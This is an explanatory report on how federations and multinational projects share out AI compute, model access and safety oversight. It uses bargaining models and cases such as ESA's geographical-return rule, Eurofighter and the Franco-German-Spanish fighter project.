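# How federations and multinational projects share out AI compute, model access and safety oversight

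## Federations, pooled projects and strategic AI capability

In June 2025 the European Union's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, closed a call for expressions of interest in AI gigafactories. These are very large AI computing facilities that the EU and its member states support by committing to buy part of their capacity. The call drew 76 submissions proposing 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The tender that followed in July 2026 will support at most seven facilities, probably spread over at least seven countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Most of the proposed sites will therefore receive no support, which gives governments that all favour the programme reason to disagree about which sites it should fund.

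Such disputes arise wherever several governments fund or govern something together. In a federation, members keep their own governments and budgets but decide some matters jointly. The term here covers the European Union, treaty-based consortia, and federal states such as the United States, so a member may be a state, a province or a whole country. A pooled project is a single programme that several members fund and govern together. It can develop within a federation, as EuroHPC did, or have its own treaty and membership, like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

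Strategic AI capability is the ability to build, run or withhold AI systems that a country's economy, security or diplomatic position comes to depend on. It requires frontier compute (computing clusters large enough to train or run the most capable models) and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

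A safety-relevant choice is one that changes the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as where to keep the weights, who may inspect the system and who may halt it. Many of these choices also determine who benefits. For example, a country that hosts the computers gets the jobs, and its courts and police have authority over the building.

### Why governments pool

The economic case for pooling starts from the difference between training a model and using it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of use rises with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own. If ten countries split a $6 billion training run evenly, each pays $600 million, and one country's use of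 the finished model takes nothing away from another's.

Governments also fear losing access to models that others control. In June 2026 the US government revoked foreign access to Mythos, then the most advanced model from the American developer Anthropic, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted the restrictions, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how far other countries depend on American decisions.

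Another motive is to combine demand. Investors in data centres want long purchase contracts before they lend, and in the United States the large cloud companies and AI laboratories can sign them. European demand is spread across millions of firms, many of which prefer to buy computing a year at a time. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, therefore urged large European companies to combine their orders, according to 冯 (2026), in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. The gigafactory programme does something similar with public money.

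It is less clear how much AI capability countries can gain by pooling their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for pooling, proposing that a partnership of mid-sized powers build frontier models. It compares this with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions, and concludes that only the partnership offers frontier performance, sovereignty and a bearable cost together. It cites as evidence that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes emigrants who now work for American companies, so it shows whom a project might recruit but is little evidence of how many would join. The partnership would also still rely on chips sold mostly by American firms. Phillips-Robins,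 Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives. In almost all of their scenarios, a country benefits from holding an indispensable position in the supply chain, which it can seek without joining a shared laboratory.

### Shares of world compute and the cost of a frontier effort

Estimates of who has the world's AI compute give the same ranking but different amounts. Abecassis and colleagues gave the United States about 75%, China 15% and the EU 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and cover the clusters it knew of in May 2025, which were a small sample. The chart in the *Blueprint* shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, while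 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate that draws on customs records, reports that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year over the same period, so older chips hardly affect the shares. The drop from 75% to 72% reflects a change of method rather than an American decline. The US share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

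An estimate of 5% still looks about right for Europe. Draghi put the EU slightly below that in September 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, estimates roughly 5% for a wider Europe that includes Norway and the United Kingdom, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It projects a brief rise to 8% in 2028, then a fall to slightly above 5% by 2031.

China's share is much harder to estimate. The *Compute Forecast* puts it at 11.5% measured by electrical power, but only about 5% measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating the cluster data for China as a lower bound.

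A country's share of AI compute can also mislead about who controls it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of those chips are in other countries. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* also notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. A government that attracts a data centre has legal jurisdiction over the building, but whether it can decide what runs inside depends on the contract with the operator.

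The cost of staying at the frontier of AI has been rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues projected costs from 2025 using historical growth rates. For one leading training run, they started with an estimated $480 million, excluding salaries, and multiplied it by 2.4 each year. For the leading cluster, they started with $3 billion and multiplied it by 1.9 each year.

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
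|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These prices cover one run and one cluster, but a serious laboratory has to pay for several runs and many failed experiments each year. The projection is also on the low side of what others expected in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

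A gigafactory is modest compared with these sums. The European Commission estimates that each needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is about a quarter of the projected price of the leading cluster in 2028, roughly when the first gigafactories could open. Seven would cost more than that cluster, so Europe could in principle afford one facility at the frontier if its governments agreed on where to put it. Linked sites can share some training work, and Abecassis and colleagues propose building on this, though they expect concentrated compute to keep some performance advantage.

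### Free-riding, coordination and distribution

Joint projects face three different problems, which people often group together as "lack of cooperation". The table shows each problem as a game between two countries, A and B. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each pair is A's net gain and the second is B's.

| Problem | The choice | Results (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Pay 4 towards a shared model, or pay nothing. Each payment brings a benefit of 3 to both countries. | Both pay: 2, 2. Only A pays: −1, 3. Only B pays: 3, −1. Neither pays: 0, 0. |
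| Pure coordination | Adopt technical standard X or Y for linking computers. | Both X: 2, 2. Both Y: 2, 2. One of each: 0, 0. |
| Distributional conflict | Put the joint facility in A or in B. | Agree on A: 3, 1. Agree on B: 1, 3. No agreement: 0, 0. |

In the free-riding game, A does better by not paying, whatever B does. If B pays, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B does not, A gets 0 instead of −1. B reasons the same way, so neither pays and each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had paid. A binding promise to pay would solve this, as would a rule excluding non-payers from the benefits.

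Pure coordination needs much less. Once one country announces it will use standard X, the other benefits from following, and neither gains by cheating.

In a distributional conflict, both countries prefer either site to no agreement, and neither would leave a deal once it was made, but each has a reason to hold out for the site it prefers. Compensation can settle this. If A hosts the facility and pays B 1 unit, each ends with 2. The compensation may be money, senior posts or a second facility elsewhere. A rule against non-payers does not help, since both countries are willing to pay. An announcement does not settle the matter either, because "we will only join if it is built here" is itself a bargaining move.

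Real projects mix the three, and mistaking one for another leads to the wrong remedy. A finance minister who refuses to fund a joint laboratory may hope to benefit from it without paying, or may object to its being in another country. The mix also differs between a project's products. Members can limit free-riding on a model by keeping the weights to themselves and setting conditions on its use, but outsiders benefit from a lower risk of accidents or stolen weights whether or not they contribute. Members are therefore likely to fight over compute and access, where each can capture a share, and to spend too little on safety, where much of the benefit goes to others.

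For AI, the bargaining comes down to three questions: where the compute goes, who controls access to the models and chips, and whether sharing a project strengthens or weakens oversight. Oversight here means the power of someone other than the managers to inspect the project, set conditions on it and stop it. The effect of sharing on oversight is not obvious, because adding members brings in more people who can notice a dangerous shortcut and object to it, but also more who can block a halt or give up an inspection right in return for a contract.

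### What earlier projects can teach

Evidence on these questions comes mostly from older programmes. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the fusion reactor ITER, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the Human Genome Project, but acknowledge that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent. The comparison is reasonable for bargaining, because ministers who must justify a contribution at home want sites, contracts and votes in return, whatever the money buys. The older programmes' treaties and accounts also show which promises members kept when costs rose or governments changed.

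But there are few cases, and they differ in many ways. When one consortium delivered and another ran years late, the reason may be the voting rule, the technology or the size of the budget, and a dozen projects are too few to separate these causes.

The record also consists mostly of projects that went ahead, because governments that discussed a joint project but never agreed left few contracts or audits behind. The documented cases therefore make agreement look easier than it is. They also make it hard to tell which concessions were necessary. If every successful consortium gave each large member a factory, the factories may have held the consortium together, or it might have survived without them and built a better product.

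Delay would also harm a shared AI project more than it would a physics laboratory. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the computing power sold each quarter would grow sixteenfold during a three-year dispute over a site, and a cluster designed at the start would be small by the end. A physics laboratory would lose time and money to such a delay, but it could still study the same things afterwards.

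The parallel with aircraft programmes is weakest in what a departing member can take with it. A partner that left an aircraft programme kept its engineers and its skill in making one section of the aeroplane, but would have needed many years and a great deal of money to build the rest. A member that leaves an AI project with a copy of the weights has the whole model, and can run it once it has enough compute. The other members can stop sending it new versions but cannot take back the one it has, so the threat of expulsion is a much weaker deterrent.

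## How bargaining over shares distorts joint decisions

Theories of international cooperation in the 1980s dealt mostly with cheating, the problem that arises when governments would all gain from a deal but each fears that another will break it. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found a different obstacle in the rules for radio, telephones and satellites, where governments disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set of deals that cannot be changed to make one government better off without making another worse off, so the dispute is only about who gets more.

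The earlier quarrel between countries A and B over a joint facility has this form. Each country names a site, and the project goes ahead only if they name the same one. The payoffs are the same as before, with A's listed first.

| | B names site A | B names site B |
|---|---|---|
| A names site A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A names site B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Nothing in the game favours one agreement over the other. Suppose each country chooses a site at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two sites. If A names its own site with probability p, B can expect p from naming site A and 3(1 − p) from naming site B. These are equal when p is three-quarters, and by the same reasoning B names its own site with probability three-quarters. The two then agree only three times in eight, and each can expect a gain of 0.75, which is less than the 1 it would have got by accepting the other's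 site at the start.

In Krasner's account, the interests and relative power of governments explain which deal they reach and why they reach none on some subjects. Much of that power comes from a member's outside option, which is what it can get by staying out, leaving or making a separate deal. Suppose A could gain 2 by building a smaller facility alone. It would then refuse site B, which brings it only 1, unless B added a side payment (compensation) of at least 1, so A can benefit from the option to build alone without using it.

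### Why lasting deals take longer to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that governments nearly always face problems of both distribution and cheating, which Krasner had treated as rival explanations. They have to agree on one of many possible deals and then hold one another to it. When members expect a deal to last, it is easier to enforce because a member that cheats has more future benefits to lose, but they also have reason to bargain longer over the terms.

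Fearon's model has two states and two acceptable deals. Each year of cooperation yields a benefit of 1, which the deals divide differently: state 1 gets x under the deal it prefers and y under the other. Until one of them gives way, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year. Both also value future benefits less than present ones, at a discount rate r. If neither gives way at once, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

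The delay grows as the two deals move further apart and shrinks as the losses from waiting rise. It also grows as the discount rate r falls, meaning governments care more about the future, because the better deal is then worth more in total and conceding today is hardly better than conceding next year. In Fearon's worked example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. The same formula gives an average delay of two years at 5% and five years at 2%.

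Trade negotiations fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American president's authority to negotiate was due to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also slow trade talks, so these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

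The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are available. If governments can offer any division of the gains and know each other's limits, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they do not know those limits, a standoff remains possible, because delay is the only way for a government to show that it can wait. Governments cannot divide a single site as finely as a budget, so the model should fit a dispute over a site better than one over contributions.

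When there are more than two members, the others may also go ahead without the one that holds out. France and Germany threatened to do this in the 1980s, raising the prospect of their own free-trade area when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled. This threat works only against a member the others can do without, so a country that makes an essential input for an AI project could hold out for longer.

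### Local benefits and shared bills

Members that agree to build something must also decide how large to make it. In *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) showed that a project with local benefits and shared costs grows too large when its host counts only its own share of the bill. Economists call this the law of 1/n, because the host pays one part in n when n members split the bill equally.

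Suppose a computing site costs x billion euros and brings its host a benefit of 10√x billion, so each extra billion spent adds less than the one before. A host that pays the whole bill should expand the site until the last billion spent brings in one billion. The benefit of an extra billion is 5/√x billion, which equals one billion when x is 25. The site then costs 25 billion euros and brings a benefit of 50 billion.

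If n members split the cost equally, the host pays only 1/n of each extra billion, so it expands the site until 5/√x equals 1/n. It therefore wants a site of size 25n².

| Members sharing the cost | Size the host wants | Benefit to the host | Host's net gain | Net gain of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 100 | −200 |

With four members, the host gains 100 while each of the others pays 100 and gets nothing. The others would normally refuse, but they may agree if each expects a site of its own. Each member then pays 400 in total for a benefit of 200. A ceiling of 25 per site would turn that loss of 200 into a gain of 25, though every member would have reason to seek an exception for itself.

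Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, offered a reason why politicians pass each other's projects. Suppose five districts share the cost of every project that passes, each has a project worth more than it costs, and any three can outvote the other two. A legislator who cannot predict who will be in the majority has a three in five chance of getting a project, but pays a share of three projects either way. The legislator's expected net gain is 60% of what it would be if all five projects passed. Passing everything is therefore sensible while the projects are worth their cost, but sharing the bill weakens the pressure to keep costs below benefits.

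Most tests of the law come from legislatures, where n is the number of seats. *Law of k/n* (2007) lists six of them. Spending rose with the number of seats in all three studies of single chambers, which covered national legislatures, American cities and counties in Georgia. In the three studies of American states with two chambers, spending rose with the size of the upper chamber. For the lower chamber, two studies found no relationship and one found that spending was lower in states with larger chambers. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* supports the theory's account of legislators' motives. It found that legislators in seven American states brought home less state money when term limits kept them from running again.

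Unlike a legislator in the minority, a member of a treaty project can often refuse to pay for a site. The effect should therefore be strongest where a standing formula pays for everyone's sites. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) describes such a formula for West German hospitals. A joint programme reimbursed hospitals for their investments, while health insurance covered their running costs. Each Land (a German federal state) had a share of the federal money based on its population, and would lose it by not building. Länder that already had enough hospitals built more, which left the country with excess capacity and the insurance system with rapidly growing deficits.

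### Protection that benefits everyone

When the cost is local and the benefit is shared, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose four countries would suffer equally from an accident at a joint AI facility, or from the theft of its model weights. Their combined expected harm is 100/(1 + s) billion euros, where s is safety spending in billions of euros. Together, the members want to minimize s + 100/(1 + s). At the margin, an extra billion of safety spending reduces the harm by 100/(1 + s)² billion, which equals one billion when s is 9. The remaining harm is then 10 billion and the total cost is 19 billion.

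A host that pays for safety alone but bears a quarter of the harm minimizes s + 25/(1 + s), so it spends 4. The harm is then 20, and the total cost rises to 24. This choice is still best for the host, which bears a cost of 9 rather than the 11.5 it would bear if it spent the jointly best amount.

Allowing the other countries to contribute does not solve the problem by itself, because each of them also bears a quarter of the harm and none gains from paying for more once s reaches 4. A side payment to the host does help. Raising s from 4 to 9 leaves the host 2.5 worse off and saves the other three 7.5 between them, so any payment between those amounts benefits all four. The four countries could also split the safety bill in proportion to the harm. Each would then pay a quarter of the cost for a quarter of the benefit, and all would choose s = 9.

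Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) proposed this matching of cost shares to benefit shares as a remedy for NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They argued that if each ally decides its own contribution, the alliance will spend too little on common defence and its larger members will pay a disproportionate share of the cost. The same happens in the AI example if one country bears half of the harm and three others bear a sixth each. The large country would spend about 6 alone. Each small country would want total spending of only about 3, so it would pay nothing.

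Olson and Zeckhauser tested the argument on fourteen NATO members in 1964 and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a member's economy and the percentage of national product it spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but spending of 7.7%, a larger share than any ally except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as an example of forces that serve a national purpose as well as a common one. Members have more reason to pay for protection that also brings them a separate national benefit.

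A small member's weakness can even help it bargain. A large ally values the common protection too much to carry out a threat to withdraw it, and gains little from the small ally's extra contribution.

### The joint-decision trap

Members find it hard to correct a bad division of money or work once a project is running. Drawing on the experience of West Germany and the European Community, Scharpf traced this difficulty to two conditions: central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments, and that consent must be unanimous or nearly so. When a project is founded, unanimity protects everyone, because a government that expects to lose can stay out. Later, failure to agree leaves the existing policy in place, so one government that still benefits can keep it going for all the others if they cannot leave or would lose a lot by leaving.

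After the recession of 1974, unemployment in some of Germany's old industrial regions became much worse than in many of the rural areas that traditionally received regional aid, but the governments could not agree to move the money. The federal government paid for additional programmes instead. Scharpf found that the Länder generally divided federal funds by a simple formula of equal shares. When they could not do so, they made sure that no Land received less than before.

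The Community's farm policy was much more expensive. France wanted open access to the European market, and Germany wanted prices high enough to protect its farmers. The compromise gave both countries what they wanted, but the high prices led to large surpluses. By 1984 the policy took 65% of the Community's spending. Germany had helped set those prices even though it paid more into the budget than it received.

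The default when members disagree also matters for safety. If each new stage needs unanimous consent, one worried member can stop the project from starting it, but one member with a valuable contract can keep the project running if unanimous consent is needed to stop.

Governments that must decide unanimously can avoid deadlock if they share a goal and trust the rules for dividing costs, because they can then discuss what works separately from who pays. If they distrust those rules, Scharpf argued, they use their vetoes on matters of substance to improve their own shares. A government might then block an inspection rule until it gets a laboratory, even if it has no objection to inspections.

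Side payments can break such a deadlock only if members can put a price on what the loser gives up. Scharpf doubted that they could do this for a loss of sovereignty, or for a loss whose size and timing nobody can predict. Safety rules often involve both kinds of loss. Foreign inspection of a national laboratory affects sovereignty, and a government that accepts a delay knows what it will lose far better than it knows the chance of the accident the delay might prevent.

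A threat to leave is another way out. The Community adjusted its budget rules in 1984 only when it faced both a possible British exit and the near-bankruptcy of its farm policy. But such a threat helps the members with the best alternatives to staying, and they may use it for any purpose. A government that could leave with a copy of an AI model would be well placed to demand a smaller bill or a weaker safety rule.

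### When distrust produces stronger checks

These arguments suggest that sharing a project weakens protection, but suspicion between members may strengthen protection. A government has little reason to invite outside inspectors into its own laboratory but may well want them in a partner's. If each member fears that another will misuse the project, copy the model or conceal an accident, all of them may accept checks that none would have imposed on itself.

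In the example of the AI facility shared by four countries, the host chose safety spending of 4 because it counted only a quarter of the harm. Suppose instead that the other three countries set the level as a condition of joining and agree to pay half the bill. With half the bill and three-quarters of the harm to count, they minimize s/2 + 75/(1 + s), where s is safety spending, and choose about 11. This is more than the jointly best 9, but spending and harm together total 19.4, compared with 24 when the host decides.

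Olson and Zeckhauser argued that a loss of goodwill need not weaken an alliance, because allies that suspect one another may keep larger armies in case they come into conflict, although they will coordinate less well. But a country can enlarge its army on its own, whereas inspecting another country requires that country's consent, which distrust can make harder to get.

Arms control in the 1950s shows the difficulty. The American government said it could not enforce a disarmament agreement without inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet government refused to admit them because it expected them to spy, and Fearon recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. In 1963 the two sides agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could detect the other's tests from outside. Satellites later made it possible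 to check limits on missiles without sending anyone in. Because the two sides distrusted each other, they accepted checks only where technology let each verify the other's compliance without learning its other secrets.

The distrustful members of a shared project also need the power to insist on higher safety spending. Their power is greatest before they join, when the host still wants their money, and they may lose it once they have paid. Even while they have that power, they might accept lower safety spending in exchange for a contract. In the AI example, each partner saves 2.5 when safety spending rises from 4 to 9, so a contract worth 3 would persuade it to accept the lower level. The host cannot afford to compensate all three partners from the 2.5 it saves by spending less. Such a deal becomes more likely if ministers care more about a contract at home, which voters see at once, than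 about a small reduction in the risk of an accident.

### What the cases can test

The histories of shared projects provide evidence on these arguments, but little on the fear of cheating. Governments bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result, as Fearon pointed out, so projects that went ahead will have had many quarrels over shares and little cheating. The clearest evidence on cost comes from aircraft and space programmes, whose members bargained openly over contracts. Comparing strict and lenient supervisors would help test the argument about distrust.

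| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Members that split the bill build more sites, or larger ones, than hosts that pay for their own. | Joint budgets regularly lead to fewer and cheaper sites. |
| Members argue longest over permanent prizes that they cannot divide, and settle sooner when they face a real deadline or exclusion. | They settle quickly on the main site but argue for years over short contracts. |
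| Members underspend on shared protection, and those with the most to lose pay for the others. | Members with very different risks fund a generous safety budget evenly. |
| Shares outlast the reasons for them, and members deal with new needs by adding money. | Members that each hold a veto regularly move money away from existing recipients. |
| Checks are strong where partners fear misuse by one another and can refuse to join, and weak where every supervisor also profits from the project. | Distrustful partners trade inspection rights for contracts, or supervisors that profit from a project still halt it. |

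## Dividing the work among member states

Governments that pay into a joint programme want their own firms and laboratories to do part of the work. Each member's share of the work is called its workshare, and ministers usually settle it by bargaining. The European Space Agency (ESA), which has 23 member states, uses a formula instead. Under its rule of geographical return, each member's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays.

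### How geographical return works

About 20% of the money members give ESA pays for mandatory activities, chiefly the science programme, and each member contributes according to the size of its economy. The rest pays for optional programmes such as rockets and telecommunications, where each government decides how much to put in.

ESA then adds up the contracts that each country's firms have won. It weights them by technological interest, so routine work counts for less than work on new technology. The return coefficient compares the member's share of the work with its share of the bill:

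return coefficient = share of weighted contracts / share of contributions

Ideally every member would have a coefficient of 1. ESA calculates the coefficient for each programme as well as overall, and a surplus in one programme does not make up for a deficit in another.

Suppose a member pays 20% of a €1,000 million programme and the minimum coefficient is 0.9. Leaving aside weights and overheads, its firms must receive 18% of the contracts, or €180 million. If they would win only €80 million in open competition, ESA has to award them another €100 million. If those contracts cost 15% more than the best competing offers, the rule adds about €15 million to the programme's cost.

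That is 1.5% of the programme's budget. If the member would otherwise have kept its €200 million at home, the other members have gained from the rule. When ESA debated reform in 2024, some governments argued that countries might contribute less without a promise of contracts, according to SpaceNews. Critics replied that choosing suppliers by nationality causes delays as well as higher prices.

The premium in the example leaves out some of the practical difficulties. ESA often limits a tender to firms from named countries, and a company leading a bid has to consider nationality when choosing partners. ESA also audits firms to see where they make decisions, do research and carry out the work, because a subsidiary may be local only on paper.

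### When a member falls short

ESA's founding rules set the lowest acceptable coefficient at 0.8 for the first three years, according to the text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. By the end of 1996 the limit was 0.96, and Sweden and Switzerland were below it. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) put their combined deficit at 33 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Members with a surplus of more than 10 million ECU had to cover it in proportion to their surpluses.

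The ministers also changed the rules for later programmes. For mandatory activities, they guaranteed each member a coefficient of 0.9, with a review every three years and any deficit made up over the next three. For optional development programmes, they let each country's contribution adjust to the value of the contracts its firms won. A country that pledged €100 million would get at least €80 million of work. If its firms won €85 million, it would pay €85 million, and if they won more than it had pledged, it could pay up to €120 million. Adjusting contributions in this way makes it easier to hold a real competition.

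Members still watch small shortfalls closely. In 2022 British organisations received 93p in contracts for every pound the United Kingdom paid in, after overheads. The British government and ESA set up a joint task force, which found extra contracts and helped firms bid for them. By the end of 2024 the figure was 99p, according to the UK Space Agency's *Record UK contract wins through European Space Agency*. The agency's later evaluation, *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025), recorded the remaining 1p shortfall as a deficit of €41.18 million.

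The current target is less clear, because ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives the required ratio only as "X", with 0.98 as an example, and ESA sets separate minimums for different categories of programme. In practice, every member gets a ratio between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. These figures can hardly be the official coefficients, because if all the contracts go to members, the coefficients must average 1 when weighted by contributions and so cannot all be below 1. The figures probably compare contracts with payments before ESA deducts its overheads.

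In June 2024 ESA's members agreed to loosen the geographic return rule by trying a new approach: holding a competition first and asking governments for money only after choosing a winner. Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness called for ESA to scrap the rule, blaming it for slowing Europe's response to changes in the rocket market. A review that December recommended fewer separate return calculations and broader programme budgets, but reaffirmed the principle. A year later, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (Aschbacher, 2025), by ESA's director general, still described updating the rule as a future task.

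The first large trial was the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies. ESA officials promised that it would have no geographical return constraints. But Payload's *ESA Selects Finalists For European Launch Challenge* reports that each company's money was to come from the country where it had its headquarters. Governments mostly paid for their own firms, so the result was much the same as under a quota. Germany, which had two of the five finalists, committed €363 million of the €902 million total, including only about €4 million for the French finalist, according to European Spaceflight's *Over €900 Million Committed to European Launcher Challenge*. When the British finalist, Orbex, closed in 2026, most of the British money was left without a recipient. European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* reports that the British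 government had not decided what to do with it.

### Europa and Eurofighter

According to ESA, the organisations that preceded it already applied a principle of fair return. One of them, the European Launcher Development Organisation, built the Europa rocket in the 1960s from a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. Italy supplied the test satellite, while Belgium and the Netherlands worked on guidance and telemetry. Each government managed the contracts with its own firms, so the central staff had little power over the people building the rocket.

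The British stage, a converted missile, performed well in early tests. From 1967 to 1971 every launch that tried to fire an upper stage failed. The French and German stages failed twice each. On the next attempt all three stages worked, but the nose cover did not come off, so the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit. On the last flight an electrical fault stopped the guidance computer. The investigators criticised the programme's management as well as the hardware, and governments cancelled it in 1973.

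Europa's successor, Ariane, reached orbit on its first attempt in 1979. Several countries again shared the work, but France paid more than 60% of the cost and its space agency managed the whole project. Engineers had also learned from Europa's failures, so the change of management does not fully explain Ariane's success. Still, Ariane shows that a rocket built in several countries can work when one body has authority over the design.

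The Eurofighter, a combat aircraft developed by Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, worked but was expensive. The partners based each country's share of the work on how many aircraft it ordered. Britain and Germany at first each planned to buy 250 aircraft and do 33% of the work. Germany later wanted only 140 but hoped to keep its share. After a long dispute, it ordered 180 and took about 30% of the work, while Britain ordered 232 and took 37%. Italian workers built the left wing and Spanish workers the right, and each country had its own final assembly line.

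Britain's National Audit Office examined the results in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), which uses the aircraft's British name. It expected Britain to spend £20.2 billion on development and production, £3.5 billion more than planned, and to get 160 aircraft instead of 232. This raised the cost of each aircraft by 75%. Part of the rise came from buying fewer aircraft, since spending the original budget on 160 would have raised the cost of each by 45%. The auditors also found that decisions needing the consent of four governments were slow, and that shortages of spare parts had kept aircraft on the ground. They did not calculate how much of the increase was due to the four assembly lines.

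### The square-root rule

Defence economists estimate such losses using the rule of thumb that the total cost of joint development grows with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft alone at a cost of 1, n countries would spend √n in total, or 1/√n each.

| Partners | Total cost | Cost to each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
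| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

If the rule is right, a joint programme costs more than one country's programme would, but it still saves every partner money. If one national aircraft programme costs 1 unit, four governments that each developed their own aircraft would spend 4 in total, while a joint programme would cost them 2.

The rule is hard to test because nobody develops the same aircraft twice. The closest thing to an experiment began in 1985, when France left the Eurofighter group and built the Rafale alone. Under a companion rule, development time grows with the cube root of the number of partners, so the Eurofighter should have taken about 1.6 times as long as the Rafale. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s. This doesn't support the companion rule, but it is a poor test because France had slowed its own programme to save money.

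The rule also seems to fit the F-35 poorly. The aircraft had nine partner countries, so the rule would put its development cost at three times that of a purely American aircraft. But the United States paid about nine-tenths of the cost, and one American company led the design. Denmark and Norway probably didn't add as much to the cost as Germany and Italy added to the Eurofighter's.

The earlier ESA example also shows that buying from second-best suppliers cannot by itself account for the doubling of cost that the rule gives for four partners. Even if a programme paid a 15% premium on every contract, its cost would rise by only 15%. The rest of the increase must come from more expensive practices, such as duplicating factories, waiting for one another's consent or adding each country's requirements to the same machine. The number of partners is probably a rough measure of how many governments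 can insist on these practices. The rule is therefore a fair warning for projects run by equal partners, but it is a poor guide when one partner is in charge.

### The end of the Franco-German-Spanish fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a partnership of equals. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched it in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the German Eurofighters by about 2040, and Spain joined soon after. The plan combined a crewed fighter, drones to fly alongside it, and a "combat cloud" to link aircraft, drones and sensors. Estimates of the total cost ranged from €80 billion to more than €100 billion.

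France and Germany paired their joint jet project with a joint tank. France would lead on the jet and Germany on the tank (Noll, 2026, *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*). Compensating one side with the lead on a second project can settle a dispute over something that can't be divided.

The French firm Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus took charge of the drones. But Airbus also represented Germany and Spain on the fighter. Each country was due a third of that work, so Airbus had two-thirds and Dassault, the supposed leader, had one-third. Dassault argued that it knew how to build a combat aircraft "from A to Z" and should have the authority to do so, but Airbus would not accept a subordinate role.

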